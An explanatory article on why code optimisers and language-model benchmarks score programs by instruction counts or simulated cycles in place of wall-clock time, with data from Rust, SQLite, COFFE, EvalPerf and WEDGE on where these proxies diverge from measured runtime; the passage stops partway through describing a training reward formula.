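# Simulated Cycle Counts and Instruction Counts as Substitutes for Measured Runtime in Code Optimisation

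## Why code optimisation is scored without a clock

Code optimisation means changing a program so that it gives the same results in less time. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have long done part of this work automatically. Superoptimisers search through equivalent instruction sequences for a faster or shorter one. More recently, researchers have trained language models to rewrite slow programs as faster ones. All of these systems need a number by which to compare versions of a program. Many use a proxy, a quantity scored in place of the obvious choice, wall-clock time (the real time that passes while the program runs). The proxy may be a count of executed instructions, a cycle count from a simulated processor, or a sum of published instruction latencies (the number of clock cycles each instruction needs to deliver its result).

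An optimiser needs a more consistent score than a programmer who times a program now and then, because it may compare thousands of candidates, many of them only a percent or two apart, and keep whichever scores best. Picking the lowest of many noisy times favours lucky runs, so random error does not average out. When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, noise in the timings also becomes noise in what the model learns. The score should also be reproducible later and on other machines, so that published results can be compared. Python Speed's *CI for performance*, a guide to benchmarking on shared machines, lists three requirements for a speed metric: little noise, a single number, and a correlation with real-world performance. Clock time is a single number and measures real-world performance directly, but it is too noisy to meet the first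 requirement.

### Where the noise comes from

A modern processor raises its clock frequency when it has power and cooling to spare and lowers it when it gets hot. The operating system also keeps switching the processor between programs, and programs that run at the same time compete for the same caches, the small fast memories between the processor and main memory.

Tratt (2022), in *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?*, measured how much runtime can vary on an ordinary laptop by running one small program 30 times on battery power with a web browser open. The fastest run took 6.69 seconds and the slowest 8.93, a third longer. Plugging the laptop in and suspending the browser cut the mean from 7.39 to 6.56 seconds and made the 99% confidence interval about five times narrower. Instruction counts for the same program, taken on a server, differed by less than one part in 100,000. Variation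 in runtime caused by heat is harder to remove. Tratt's group had to drop a water-cooled desktop machine from an earlier experiment because it overheated fairly often, and even servers in an air-conditioned basement occasionally slowed themselves down.

Runtimes are also hard to compare on rented machines, because the customer rarely knows which machine will run the code. On one cloud machine, five runs of the benchmark used by Python Speed varied by 1.5%. A few minutes later, the same code, perhaps on a different machine, was about 5% faster in every run. A programmer who had edited the code in between would have attributed the speedup to the edit.

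The worst figures for timing noise come from training. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, first timed programs on the same computers that were running the language model. They ranked each program against a fixed set of human solutions, then reran it unchanged. A program's rank differed by 41 percentage points on average between its best and worst reruns, and by 74 in one case. The same program would have received a reward for reaching the top 30% on one run and not on the next. With no added load, 294 of 724 timing jobs failed to finish. When the researchers added background work equal to twice the machine's capacity, 613 failed.

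Chambon and colleagues describe a measured time with a simple model:

observed time = true time × (1 + *m*) + *a*

Here *m* is a proportional error, such as a processor running 3% slow, and *a* is a fixed one, such as a delay in starting the program. The fixed error distorts the timing most in short tests. The group's initial programming-contest tests ran for 0.088 seconds on average, while old and new timings from its execution service differed by a fixed offset of 0.053 seconds, or 60% of the average test's runtime. Most benchmarks for code-writing models consist of short tests because their designers wrote them to check correctness.

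### Timing a program against itself

Timing a program against an exact copy of itself shows how much apparent speedup comes from noise. Speedup is old running time divided by new running time, so the correct result is 1×. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a tool built for careful timing. The mean apparent speedup was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×.

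Some of the excess in the mean comes from averaging ratios. A pair measured at 2× and another at 0.5× average to 1.25×, although the two errors are the same factor in opposite directions. The spread is a bigger problem. Shypula and colleagues count a program as optimised if it runs at least 10% faster, and the average do-nothing edit in their test would have met that threshold. They also let a model write eight versions of each program and keep the fastest correct one. If each of eight unchanged copies had an independent 5% chance of an apparent 1.91× speedup, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A model that had learnt only to copy its input could then appear to nearly double the speed of a third of the test set.

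The same group found the problem in data that others had published. CodeNet, a large public archive of programming-contest submissions, lists a processor time for each entry. For one problem, two submissions contained the same template code and had run in the same environment, yet their recorded times implied a speedup of 2.44×. A model trained on this pair would have no real improvement to learn from. The group discarded CodeNet's times and re-timed the programs in gem5, a widely used processor simulator, to build PIE, a dataset of human edits that made programs faster.

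Benchmarks that rely on a single timing are prone to the same error. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four benchmarks, two of which run each program only once. Every task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. When the researchers ran both 30 times on all 1,538 tasks, the "faster" solution was significantly faster in 6.11% of cases. Noise is only part of the explanation, because many of the test inputs were too small to show a real improvement. But of 308 failed cases the researchers read by hand, 99 contained no meaningful change, including one that only reordered its conditional statements.

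Measured runtime can still be useful. Espíndola, a developer on the LLVM compiler project, reports in *Some tips for benchmarking* (2016) a variation of about 0.01% on a three-second run after reserving a processor core for the program, switching off that core's second hardware thread and disabling the automatic frequency boost. Longer workloads help too. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the identical-pairs test on 32 scientific applications, and the unmodified programs measured between 0.923× and 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of optimisation tasks from real software projects, overall scores varied by less than 0.5% across three evaluations.

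Timing noise can largely be overcome by running programs for several seconds each on a quiet, dedicated machine. This is practical for 32 applications, but much less so for PIE, whose labels took more than 42 million separate simulations of mostly tiny programs, or for a search that must score each candidate quickly. Other laboratories would also need the same hardware to reproduce measured runtimes. A deterministic proxy gives the same result on any machine, even a busy shared cluster.

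### What a proxy keeps and what it drops

The time that a processor spends on a program is the product of three factors:

time = instruction count × CPI × cycle time

The instruction count is the number of instructions the processor completes, or retires. It excludes instructions that the processor starts on a guess about what comes next and discards when the guess is wrong. CPI, or cycles per instruction, is the average number of clock cycles spent per executed instruction. It depends on both the program and the processor. It can fall below 1 because a modern processor completes several instructions in one cycle when they do not depend on each other, and it rises when instructions have to wait for data from memory. Cycle time is the length of one clock tick, the inverse of the frequency. At 3 GHz, it is a third of a nanosecond.

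Suppose two programs do the same job on a 3 GHz processor. The first executes 1.0 billion instructions at 0.5 cycles per instruction, so it takes 0.5 billion cycles, or 0.167 seconds. The second executes 0.8 billion instructions at 1.5 cycles per instruction, so it takes 1.2 billion cycles, or 0.4 seconds. A score based on instruction counts would rate the second program 20% better, even though it takes 2.4 times as long to run.

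Proxies for runtime fall into three families. An instruction count treats cycles per instruction (CPI) as the same for every program. A simulated cycle count comes from running the program on a software model of a processor, which calculates the CPI that such a processor would have. A latency estimate adds up published costs for the instructions in a piece of code, usually without running it. All three are highly repeatable because none depends on the real machine's clock frequency or its other users.

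What these proxies leave out causes two kinds of error. One is giving work too much or too little weight for the time it takes on hardware. Python Speed compares a program that goes through memory in order with one that jumps around at random. Both execute 1,700,573,870 instructions, give or take ten, so they score almost the same by instruction count. But in a simulation of the caches, the orderly program fails to find its data in the nearest cache on 6.2% of accesses and the random one on 99.8%, and each failure means a wait for slower memory.

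A program can spend time on things the proxy doesn't count. The standard example is waiting for a disk, because a processor executes no instructions for a program that is waiting. Tratt wrote a tool that searches a large set of files for a pattern, then split it into two threads so that one could load files while the other searched. Wall-clock time fell by about 7%, from 2.85 to 2.65 seconds, but the instruction count rose by about 5% because passing data between threads takes extra instructions. Going by the count alone, Tratt would have rejected the faster version.

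Better weights can correct a proxy that counts work but weights it wrongly. For example, giving cache misses a larger weight will separate the program that accesses memory in order from the one that accesses it at random. Changing the weights cannot correct for work the proxy leaves out, because there is no count to multiply.

### Repeatable and still wrong

A score is repeatable if the same program gets the same value every time, and accurate if the value tracks the program's running time on real hardware. A repeatable score can look trustworthy without being accurate. For example, a metric that returned 24.5 for every program would be perfectly repeatable but useless for comparing their speed. LLVM's *Benchmarking tips* tells developers that low noise is "required, but not sufficient", and cites a 2009 experiment on how programs are laid out in memory.

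In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at the less aggressive O2. They took twelve C programs from a standard benchmark suite and varied two things that should not matter. One was the link order, the order in which the build process joins the compiled pieces of a program. The other was the total size of the environment variables, the text settings that Unix passes to every program it starts.

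Link order and environment size both changed the measured speedup. On an Intel Core 2 machine, the program perlbench ran anywhere from 7% slower to 8% faster at O3, depending only on link order. For the program lbm, changing the environment size moved the speedup between 0.88× and 1.09×. These were extreme cases, and the median spread from link order was 2% on the Core 2 and 8% on an older Pentium 4. For comparison, the group surveyed the research literature of the time and found a median reported speedup of 10%.

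Environment size and link order can change a program's runtime by moving its data and code in memory. Unix loads the environment variables into memory ahead of the program's stack, where the program keeps its local variables, so a longer setting shifts the stack by a few bytes. Changing the link order shifts the program's code. Caches and other hardware structures divide memory into fixed blocks, and after a shift, a loop or variable that fitted into one block may straddle two. When Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address every time, the effect of environment size disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies its environment to another region of memory.

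Repeating the measurements does not remove this bias. The group ran each setup several times and got tight confidence intervals around each of the contradictory answers. Deliberately varying the layout does help. Across 484 combinations of link order and environment size, O3 sped up perlbench by a factor of 1.007, plus or minus 0.003, whereas measurements from a single layout could show a much larger speedup or slowdown. *Stabilizer*, a research tool presented in 2013, automates this variation by repeatedly shuffling a program's code and data in memory while it runs. Using it, its developers could not distinguish the effect of O3 over O2 from noise across the whole benchmark suite.

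Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the simulator m5, a forerunner of gem5, and found that link order alone made the O3 speedup of the compression program bzip2 vary between 0.8× and 1.1×. Because they could read the simulator's source code, they could trace the variation to whether one heavily used loop fitted into a single cache line, the block in which a cache stores data. Every simulated run of a given program file starts from the same layout, so if that layout happens to make an edit look 10% better, the simulator will report the same 10% on every rerun. To find out how much of the improvement is due to the layout, a researcher has to relink the program and simulate it again.

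## Counting instructions with hardware counters and Cachegrind

An instruction count is the simplest proxy for runtime. A programmer can read it from counters built into the processor or run the program on a simulated processor that counts instructions. The two methods usually give similar totals, although they treat a few instructions differently, and simulation is much slower.

### The processor's own counters

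Modern processors have hardware performance counters that count events such as completed instructions, clock cycles and cache misses while a program runs at close to full speed. On Linux, the command `perf stat` runs a program and prints the totals. The usual event for counting instructions is `instructions:u`. The "u" stands for user mode, in which the processor runs a program's own code and its libraries. When the program asks the operating system to read a file or supply more memory, the processor switches to kernel mode. According to *counters.rs*, an annotated source file in the Rust compiler's profiling library measureme, the counter then pauses until the program resumes. Leaving out the kernel makes the count steadier, because the kernel's work depends partly on what else the machine is doing. It also means time spent in the kernel doesn't affect the score.

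A program that takes the same path through its code should retire the same number of instructions every time. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, tested how close real counters come to this. They wrote a test program in machine-level instructions so they could work out its exact instruction count (about 227 million) by reading the code. They ran it ten times on each of eleven machines with x86-64 processors, the type found in most PCs and servers.

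On every machine, the count was slightly too high and varied between runs. Each hardware interrupt, a signal from a timer or device that makes the processor pause the program and run the kernel, added one instruction. Each page fault, which typically occurs when a program first touches a new page of memory, also added one. This is probably because the instruction that returns control to the program starts in kernel mode but finishes in user mode, when the counter is running again. Rust developers found the same effect while adding counters to their compiler's profiler. *Hardware performance counter support (via `rdpmc`)*, their report, describes about 300 extra instructions per second on a machine whose timer fired 300 times a second.

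These errors are tiny. Weaver and colleagues also tested SPEC CPU 2000, a suite of real programs, most of which execute billions of instructions, and no count varied by more than 711 instructions between runs. But the counts differed by up to about 0.6% from those of Pin, a software tool used as a reference, and the group could not fully explain this larger difference. An offset that repeats on every run matters little when comparing two versions of a program on the same machine, but it matters more when comparing counts from different processor models.

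### Why identical runs still differ

For the Rust compiler, most of the variation in instruction counts came from the program itself. Linux normally places a program's code and data at different addresses on every run, a security measure called address space layout randomisation. The compiler keeps much of its data in hash tables, which compute each item's position from a key. Some of those keys are memory addresses, so a new layout puts items in different positions and changes how many steps it takes to find them. In a compilation of about 43 billion instructions, the count varied by ±2.5 million with randomisation on and by less than ±10,000 with it off.

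The remaining causes were harder to find. The count depended on how many digits were in the process ID, which the operating system gives each running program. The compiler put this ID in a file name, and a longer name shifted later data in memory. In compilations of more than ten seconds, a timer in the memory allocator had a similar effect. AMD's Zen processors also introduced an error, because they sometimes retire instructions early based on a prediction and, if the prediction is wrong, run them again without correcting the counter.

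After the developers fixed these problems and subtracted interrupts, the instruction count for the longest-running stage of one compilation varied by ±4.5 in 17 billion, while its measured time varied by about 5%.

Counts are also very stable without this much preparation. In *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?*, Tratt made 30 runs of a small awk script that calculates a Fibonacci number. The mean count was 12,229,930,650 instructions, with a 99% confidence interval of ±8,701, and the mean time was 7.391 ± 0.260 seconds. Relative to the mean, the interval for time was about 50,000 times as wide as the interval for instructions.

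That comparison exaggerates the advantage of counting, because the counts came from a server and the times from the laptop. On the same server, which was mostly idle, the script took 0.950 ± 0.002 seconds. The interval for time was 0.2% of the mean, still about 3,000 times as wide as the interval for instruction counts.

### Counting on a synthetic processor

Cachegrind belongs to Valgrind, a set of tools that run programs on a synthetic processor. When a program reaches a piece of machine code for the first time, Valgrind translates it, adds counting instructions and runs the result. The total count appears in the output as "I refs", short for instruction cache references, which Valgrind's *Cachegrind* manual defines as equivalent to instructions executed. Cachegrind also gives an exact count for each function and line of source code. A related tool, Callgrind, records which functions call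 which others, so it can show a function's instruction count with everything it calls included.

The main drawback is speed. In *What is perf.rust-lang.org measuring and why is "instructions:u" the default?*, an online discussion among Rust developers, one participant estimated that Callgrind's slowdown was closer to 10× than 100×. Simulating caches or branches roughly doubles the running time again, according to Valgrind's *Callgrind* manual. Valgrind also runs only one thread at a time, so it represents parallel programs poorly. But one run is usually enough, and the result barely depends on the machine. On the rented machines where Python Speed's benchmark times differed by about 5%, ten Cachegrind counts, each about 2.27 billion instructions, differed by at most 12 instructions.

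Some x86 instructions repeat themselves, such as one that copies a block of memory of any length. Hardware counters count such an instruction once, while Cachegrind counts every repetition, so the two counts can differ greatly. A test program by Weaver and colleagues uses many of these instructions, and its 227 million retired instructions corresponded to between 10 and 15 billion micro-operations, the smaller steps into which a processor breaks its instructions. Replacing an ordinary copying loop with a repeating instruction can therefore greatly reduce the hardware count, whether or not the copy gets faster.

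Cachegrind can also simulate caches and branch prediction, the processor's guesses about which way a program will go next. The cache model is based on an AMD Athlon from about 2002, with separate first-level caches for instructions and data and one last-level cache. It does not include the kernel's use of the caches or the translation from a program's addresses to physical ones. The branch predictor represents processors from around 2004. Valgrind's developers describe both simulations as basic and leave them off by default. They recommend perf for real cache or branch data.

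### Estimating cycles from cache counts

To take waits for memory into account, Iai and Gungraun, two tools for benchmarking Rust code, combine the simulated cache counts into an estimate of cycles:

estimated cycles = L1 hits + 5 × LL hits + 35 × RAM hits

An L1 hit is a memory access served by a first-level cache, an LL hit is one served by the last-level cache, and a RAM hit is one that goes to main memory. Sample outputs from both tools match these weights. In Gungraun's example, 2,359 L1 hits, no LL hits and 3 RAM hits give 2,359 + 0 + 105 = 2,464 estimated cycles.

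For a program with 1,000,000 L1 hits, 10,000 LL hits and 2,000 RAM hits, the estimate is:

1,000,000 + 5 × 10,000 + 35 × 2,000 = 1,120,000 cycles

Only 0.2% of the accesses go to main memory, but they make up about 6% of the estimate.

Fetching an instruction also counts as an access, so the formula equals the instruction count, plus the number of data reads and writes, plus 4 for each LL hit and 34 for each RAM hit.

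The weights are rough. Python Speed uses the same ones because they matched a particular Intel Haswell server fairly well. KCachegrind, a graphical viewer for these profiles, uses a simplified version of the formula with weights of 1, 10 and 100, which would raise the estimate in the example above to 1,300,000. The choice of weights matters more for programs that often miss the cache. The table shows the estimates from both sets of weights for Python Speed's two programs, one that accesses memory in order and one that accesses it at random.

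| Memory access | Instructions | Estimated cycles (1, 5, 35) | Estimated cycles (1, 10, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 1.70 billion | 2.95 billion | 4.58 billion |
| At random | 1.70 billion | 11.95 billion | 30.46 billion |

Both sets of weights correctly identify the random program as slower, but one makes it about 4 times slower and the other 6.7 times.

Python Speed also compared the formula's estimates with measured times for the random program at several array sizes. The estimates followed the times fairly well but were too high for small arrays. Cachegrind does not simulate a second-level cache, so it treats data that a real processor would find there as coming from the slower last-level cache.

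The formula also adds the full penalty for every miss, although a modern processor can fetch several pieces of data at once if it doesn't need one to find the next. Ten overlapping memory accesses may take little longer than one, but the formula adds 350 cycles for them. Processors also prefetch, which means they detect regular access patterns and load data before the program needs it. In the program that reads memory in order, RAM hits account for 30% of the estimated cycles, and prefetching would probably hide much of that delay on real hardware. Callgrind can simulate a prefetcher, but the simulation assumes that the data always arrives in time.

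The formula also counts at least one cycle per instruction, although a processor can complete several instructions in one cycle. The estimate therefore predicts actual cycles poorly. Gungraun's developers intend it mainly for comparing versions of the same code, and recommend also measuring wall-clock time to check how fast a program will seem to its users.

### Tiny improvements in SQLite and the Rust compiler

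The developers of SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and web browsers, run a test program of about 30,000 database commands under Cachegrind after every significant change. They call the results CPU cycles, but the Cachegrind output they publish shows instruction counts. They report that these figures are repeatable to seven or more digits, while wall-clock times are barely repeatable beyond the first.

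Counting instructions lets the developers keep changes that reduce the count by 0.1%, 0.05% or even less, which they could not detect with a clock. Between 2008 and January 2025, the instruction count for the standard workload fell to about 29% of its original value. At 0.1% per change, that reduction would have taken about 1,250 changes. Most of it came between 2013 and 2017, when the developers first applied this method.

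The count is repeatable only if the compiler stays the same, because a different compiler produces different instructions. SQLite's developers took all 61 measurements in their published graph with the same version of GCC, on a machine they switched off in early 2025. In a January 2026 update, they explained that repeating the series with a newer compiler would be a lot of work for little benefit. The graph therefore stops in 2025, although they still measure every release with a new script.

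The Rust compiler's developers use hardware counters instead. They benchmark the compiler after every merged change, according to the rustc-dev-guide, the project's manual for contributors. *Exploring the Rust compiler benchmark suite* (2023) describes a suite of about fifty pieces of Rust code, most of which the compiler processes almost fifty times per test. The tests run on a dedicated machine with address randomisation, frequency scaling and hyper-threading (running two threads on one core) switched off. Even so, a member of the compiler's performance group doubts in the article that wall-clock time could ever reliably reveal small changes there. The developers of OCaml, another programming language, have also added counts of retired instructions to their nightly benchmark reports because running time is so noisy.

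In the Rust developers' discussion, Nicholas Nethercote, who wrote Cachegrind and has spent years speeding up the Rust compiler, described a change that should not have affected performance. Most instruction counts moved by less than 0.2%, with extremes of −1.1% and +1.3%, while many of the times moved by more than 1%, with extremes of −8.9% and +9.7%. The counts vary more here than between reruns of one program, presumably because the example compares two different builds of the compiler. Nethercote thinks instruction counts can reliably detect an improvement of 0.3%.

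A lower instruction count does not always mean a shorter runtime. In 2025 the Rust compiler moved to version 21 of LLVM, which it uses to generate machine code. *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025* (Nethercote, 2025) reports that the mean instruction count fell by 1.70% and the mean cycle count by 0.90%, but mean wall-clock time rose by 0.26%. These counts imply that cycles per instruction (CPI) rose by about 0.8%, which offset nearly half of the reduction in instructions. The rise in time may be noise, but there is no sign of the 1.7% speedup that the instruction count would suggest.

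### Where the count misprices work

An instruction count weights every instruction equally, so it misrepresents the time taken by any instruction that is slower or faster than average. The causes Nethercote lists are cache misses, mispredicted branches and slow instructions such as integer division.

As an example of branch misprediction, suppose a loop goes through a million numbers, adds up those above a threshold and jumps past the addition for the rest. The processor predicts almost every jump correctly if the numbers are sorted, but mispredicts about half of them if the numbers are in random order and half are above the threshold. At 15 cycles per misprediction, a plausible figure for a modern processor, the random order adds about 7.5 million cycles. The instruction count is the same in both cases because it leaves out discarded instructions.

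An integer division can take many times as long as an addition, but both count as one instruction. Compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication and a few faster operations. This can make a program faster while increasing its instruction count, so an optimiser guided by the count could choose the slower version.

Instruction counts tend to exaggerate the improvement from wide vector instructions. A 256-bit vector addition adds eight pairs of 32-bit numbers at once, so a loop rewritten to use it may need only about an eighth as many instructions. The loop will run eight times as fast only if the processor executes the wide instructions as quickly as the ordinary ones and the data arrives fast enough. If the numbers are in main memory, both versions may spend most of their time waiting for them.

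The order of instructions also affects runtime. Two programs with the same mix of instructions can run at different speeds if each instruction in one of them depends on the result of the one before.

### When the count is a safe guide

If the clock frequency stays the same, the effect of a change on the time that the processor spends on a program is:

new time ÷ old time = (new count ÷ old count) × (new CPI ÷ old CPI)

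The instruction count is a good guide to runtime when CPI hardly differs between the two versions. The larger the saving in instructions, the more CPI can rise without cancelling it out. A 0.3% rise in CPI wouldn't matter for an optimisation that halves the count, but it would cancel out one that saves 0.3%.

Nethercote thinks instruction counts and wall-clock time rarely diverge much in practice, although there are known reasons why they can. Mozilla's *How to speed up the Rust compiler one last time* (2020) ranks instruction counts as the most useful kind of profile for finding improvements, well ahead of cycles. Nethercote's experience comes largely from compilers and Mozilla's JavaScript engine, where a typical change affects a small part of a large program and leaves most of the instruction mix unchanged. Nethercote also regularly checks wall-clock times.

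Tratt is more cautious and generally uses wall-clock time for large programs, since that is what people notice. Tratt considers instruction counts more suitable for a single function, which often runs too briefly to time accurately and can be hard to isolate and repeat in a loop. Tratt prefers Cachegrind for this because perf gets its figures for individual functions by sampling, which is noisy for small ones. Tratt has also followed Nethercote in using counts to compare two versions of a large program after a small change, but warns that it is hard to know which changes are small enough to be safe. Instruction counts don't help in either case if the change affects time spent waiting, as it did when Tratt split a file search into two threads.

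Some of the Rust developers preferred to count cycles, which include the effects of cache misses, branch mispredictions and slow instructions. One argued that carefully controlling the machine and repeating runs could make cycle counts steady enough. Nethercote agreed that cycles track wall-clock time more closely than instructions do, but saw little point in using them because they are very noisy.

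For small edits, instruction counts have another advantage over cycles and time. An edit can shift a program's code and data in memory, and Mytkowicz and colleagues found that such shifts alone could change a program's speed by several percent. These shifts have little effect on the instruction count, so for a saving of 0.3% it may be a better guide than a precise timing of a single build. The advantage is smaller for optimisers that replace whole algorithms or rewrite loops with vector instructions, because those changes can alter CPI far more than a shift in memory would, and the instruction count does not measure CPI.

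## Instruction counts as a score for code written by language models

Two programs that a language model writes for the same problem can differ far more than two versions of the Rust compiler. One may sort a list where the other builds a lookup table, so both the instruction count and the cycles per instruction (CPI) can change. Researchers still adopted the instruction count as a benchmark score, and by 2025 as a training reward, mainly because it is stable. They have paid less attention to whether the program with the lower count also runs faster.

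### Two benchmarks that count instructions

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced EvalPerf, a benchmark of 121 Python tasks, in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*. The tasks come from older benchmarks whose small inputs test only correctness, so for each task they had a language model write a function that generates inputs of adjustable size. They doubled the size until a solution took more than 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory, then used the processor's hardware counters to count the instructions each solution executed.

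EvalPerf scores a program by comparing its instruction count with those of other solutions. For each task, it takes correct solutions from 21 models, sorts them from highest to lowest count and starts a new level wherever the count drops by more than about 20%. Suppose the slowest level holds 20% of the solutions, the middle one 50% and the fastest 30%. A new program that beats the slowest solution in the middle level, but not the slowest in the fastest level, scores 70%. A normalised version of the score ignores how many solutions each level holds, so the same program scores 67% for reaching the second of three levels.

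Scores for three models hardly changed across two desktops, a workstation and a server, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of at most 0.4%. This shows that other laboratories can reproduce the scores. The comparison did not test whether the scores track running time, because it did not measure running time and all four machines executed nearly the same instructions.

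Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, built a larger benchmark. It has 756 Python problems, of which 398 ask for a single function and 358 for a complete program. The group generated 20 demanding tests per problem and kept the five with the highest instruction counts. Their score, efficient@k, adapts pass@k, the usual measure of correctness, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests:

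efficient@k = average over problems of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)]

Here *n* is the number of programs the model wrote for a problem, and *c* is how many of them are correct and have a lower instruction count than the best reference solution. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one problem. Six are correct, and three of those have a lower instruction count than the reference. Then efficient@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and efficient@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53, while pass@1 and pass@2 are 0.60 and 0.87.

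Efficient@k has no margin, so a 0.1% difference in instruction count from the reference can decide whether a program counts as efficient. Small changes in CPI can easily reverse such a difference. EvalPerf is less exposed to this problem because its levels are at least 20% apart, although a small difference can still move a program across a boundary.

The best efficient@1 scores were 47.0% on the function problems and 46.5% on the complete programs, from models with a pass@1 of 79.9% and 89.1% respectively. Peng and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the correct programs are slower than the reference solutions. The "speedups" they report, of up to 8.28×, are ratios of instruction counts, not of running times.

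They find that models write less efficient code for complete programs than for single functions. This may be partly because each function is compared with a single reference solution, while each complete program is compared with the best of about 67.

### What a correlation across problems measures

To justify using counts, Peng and colleagues ran the reference solutions from COFFE's four source benchmarks 12 times each on their original tests and dropped the highest and lowest readings. They then measured how much the other ten varied and how closely counts correlated with times.

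| Measure | HumanEval | MBPP | Code Contests | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in count | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Variation in time | 5.65% | 5.31% | 2.37% | 2.47% |
| Correlation of count with time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The counts are far more stable than the times. The correlations also look like strong evidence that counts can replace times. Peng and colleagues explain them with the equation that gives running time as the product of instruction count, cycles per instruction (CPI) and cycle time. They argue that CPI and cycle time depend on the machine, so only the instruction count depends on the program. If so, the program with the higher count would always be slower on a given machine.

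But CPI also depends on the program. In *SPEC CPU2026*, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran the 2017 and 2026 versions of a standard processor benchmark suite on the same nine machines. In one group of integer programs, the median number of instructions completed per cycle was 1.60 for the older suite and 2.10 for the newer one, which correspond to CPIs of about 0.63 and 0.48.

One likely reason COFFE's correlations are so high is that all the solutions are in Python. A Python program runs inside an interpreter, a compiled program that executes a short piece of machine code for each Python operation. Most of the instructions that the processor counts belong to the interpreter, whichever problem the program solves, so CPI probably varies less than it would among compiled C++ programs. CPI can still change when a solution passes its work to a library written in C.

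The correlations are probably also high because the problems differ greatly in size. When one problem takes a hundred times as much work as another, instruction count and runtime both rise about a hundredfold, and these differences dominate the correlation. HumanEval and MBPP have only one reference solution per problem, so their correlations of 1.00 are based entirely on solutions to different problems. Code Contests and APPS have dozens of solutions per problem, but Peng and colleagues give a single correlation for each benchmark and none for solutions to the same problem.

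The invented numbers below show how little such a correlation can reveal about two solutions to the same problem. In each problem, solution B executes 20% fewer instructions than solution A but takes 20% longer.

| Problem | A: instructions | A: time | B: instructions | B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 million | 5 ms | 8 million | 6 ms |
| Medium | 100 million | 50 ms | 80 million | 60 ms |
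| Large | 1,000 million | 500 ms | 800 million | 600 ms |

Across all six programs, the correlation between instruction count and time is 0.97, which is within the range that COFFE reports. Yet in every problem, the slower solution has the lower count. A benchmark or training reward has to choose between solutions A and B to the same problem, and an instruction count isn't needed to show that the large problem takes longer than the small one. A better test would be rank agreement within each problem, meaning how often instruction count and measured time put two solutions in the same order.

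### Counts and times for the same edits

Comparing the two measures on edits to the same programs comes closer to this test. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for this comparison, although it studies test inputs rather than proxies. Its tool, WEDGE, looks for inputs that make a particular program slow. A language model compares a fast run with a slow one and writes conditions that seem to cause the slowness, such as an array in reverse order. A fuzzer, which tries large numbers of altered inputs, then searches for inputs that meet those conditions.

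The group used instruction counts as their main measure. Over five runs of each program, runtime varied by 12% on average and instruction counts by 0.03%. They chose hardware counters over gem5 because simulation is slow and does not necessarily reflect performance on a physical machine, but the second objection also applies to instruction counts. They cite COFFE's correlations to support using counts, but those correlations come from Python programs, and most of the group's own experiments used C++.

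Yang and colleagues also attribute much of the variation in time to reading large input files. This is a reason to prefer a steadier measure, but users also have to wait while files are read.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues re-evaluated three versions of the language model CodeLlama 13B that the PIE project had trained to speed up C++ programs. The versions differed in the human edits used to train them. Yang and colleagues calculated each version's average improvement in instruction count and in measured runtime, first with ordinary tests and then with WEDGE's more demanding ones.

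| Training edits | Ordinary tests: by count | Ordinary tests: by clock | WEDGE tests: by count | WEDGE tests: by clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality selection | 1.32× | 0.93× | 1.62× | 1.18× |
| Labelled with a target speed | 1.98× | 1.13× | 1.99× | 1.29× |
| All edits | 1.21× | 1.32× | 3.01× | 1.38× |

With ordinary tests, programs from the model trained on the high-quality selection appeared 32% better by instruction count but 7% worse by running time. The model trained on all edits ranked last by instruction count but first by running time. With WEDGE's tests, the three models ranked in the same order on both measures, but the best model's improvement was threefold by instruction count and only 38% by running time.

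Measured by clock time, the model trained on all edits made 56.5% of programs at least 10% faster in ordinary tests, but measured by instruction count, it did so for only 4.4%. Random noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a measured time can't make more than half of unchanged programs look faster, so either many programs really became faster without executing fewer instructions, or something systematic affected the timings.

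The timings also seem to include a large fixed amount of time for tasks such as starting the program or reading its input. WEDGE's inputs had a median instruction count more than 75 times that of inputs from an ordinary fuzzer, but their median time was only 1.8 times as long. Fixed overhead makes every speedup look smaller, which may explain much of the gap between 3.01× and 1.38×. It cannot turn an improvement into the slowdown measured for the high-quality selection.

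Python edits show a similar gap. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 280 slow Python solutions, with and without profiles of how each program ran. With profiles from WEDGE's tests, the rewritten programs executed 49% fewer instructions but took only 26% less time. With profiles from ordinary tests, the reductions were 40% and 23%, and with no profiles, 31% and 16%. The three conditions rank in the same order by either measure, but the savings in time were little more than half the savings in instructions.

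### Rewarding low counts in training

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, made the instruction count part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,768 programming problems. The model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and the team scored the correct ones against each other. This avoids the need for a reference solution, which may not be the fastest possible, and raises the standard as the model improves.

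The reward for a correct program depends on the logarithm of its instruction count. The correct program with the highest count gets 1 point. If *N* is another program's count and *N*max the highest in the group, then the reward is:

reward = 1 + log(*N*max ÷ *N*)

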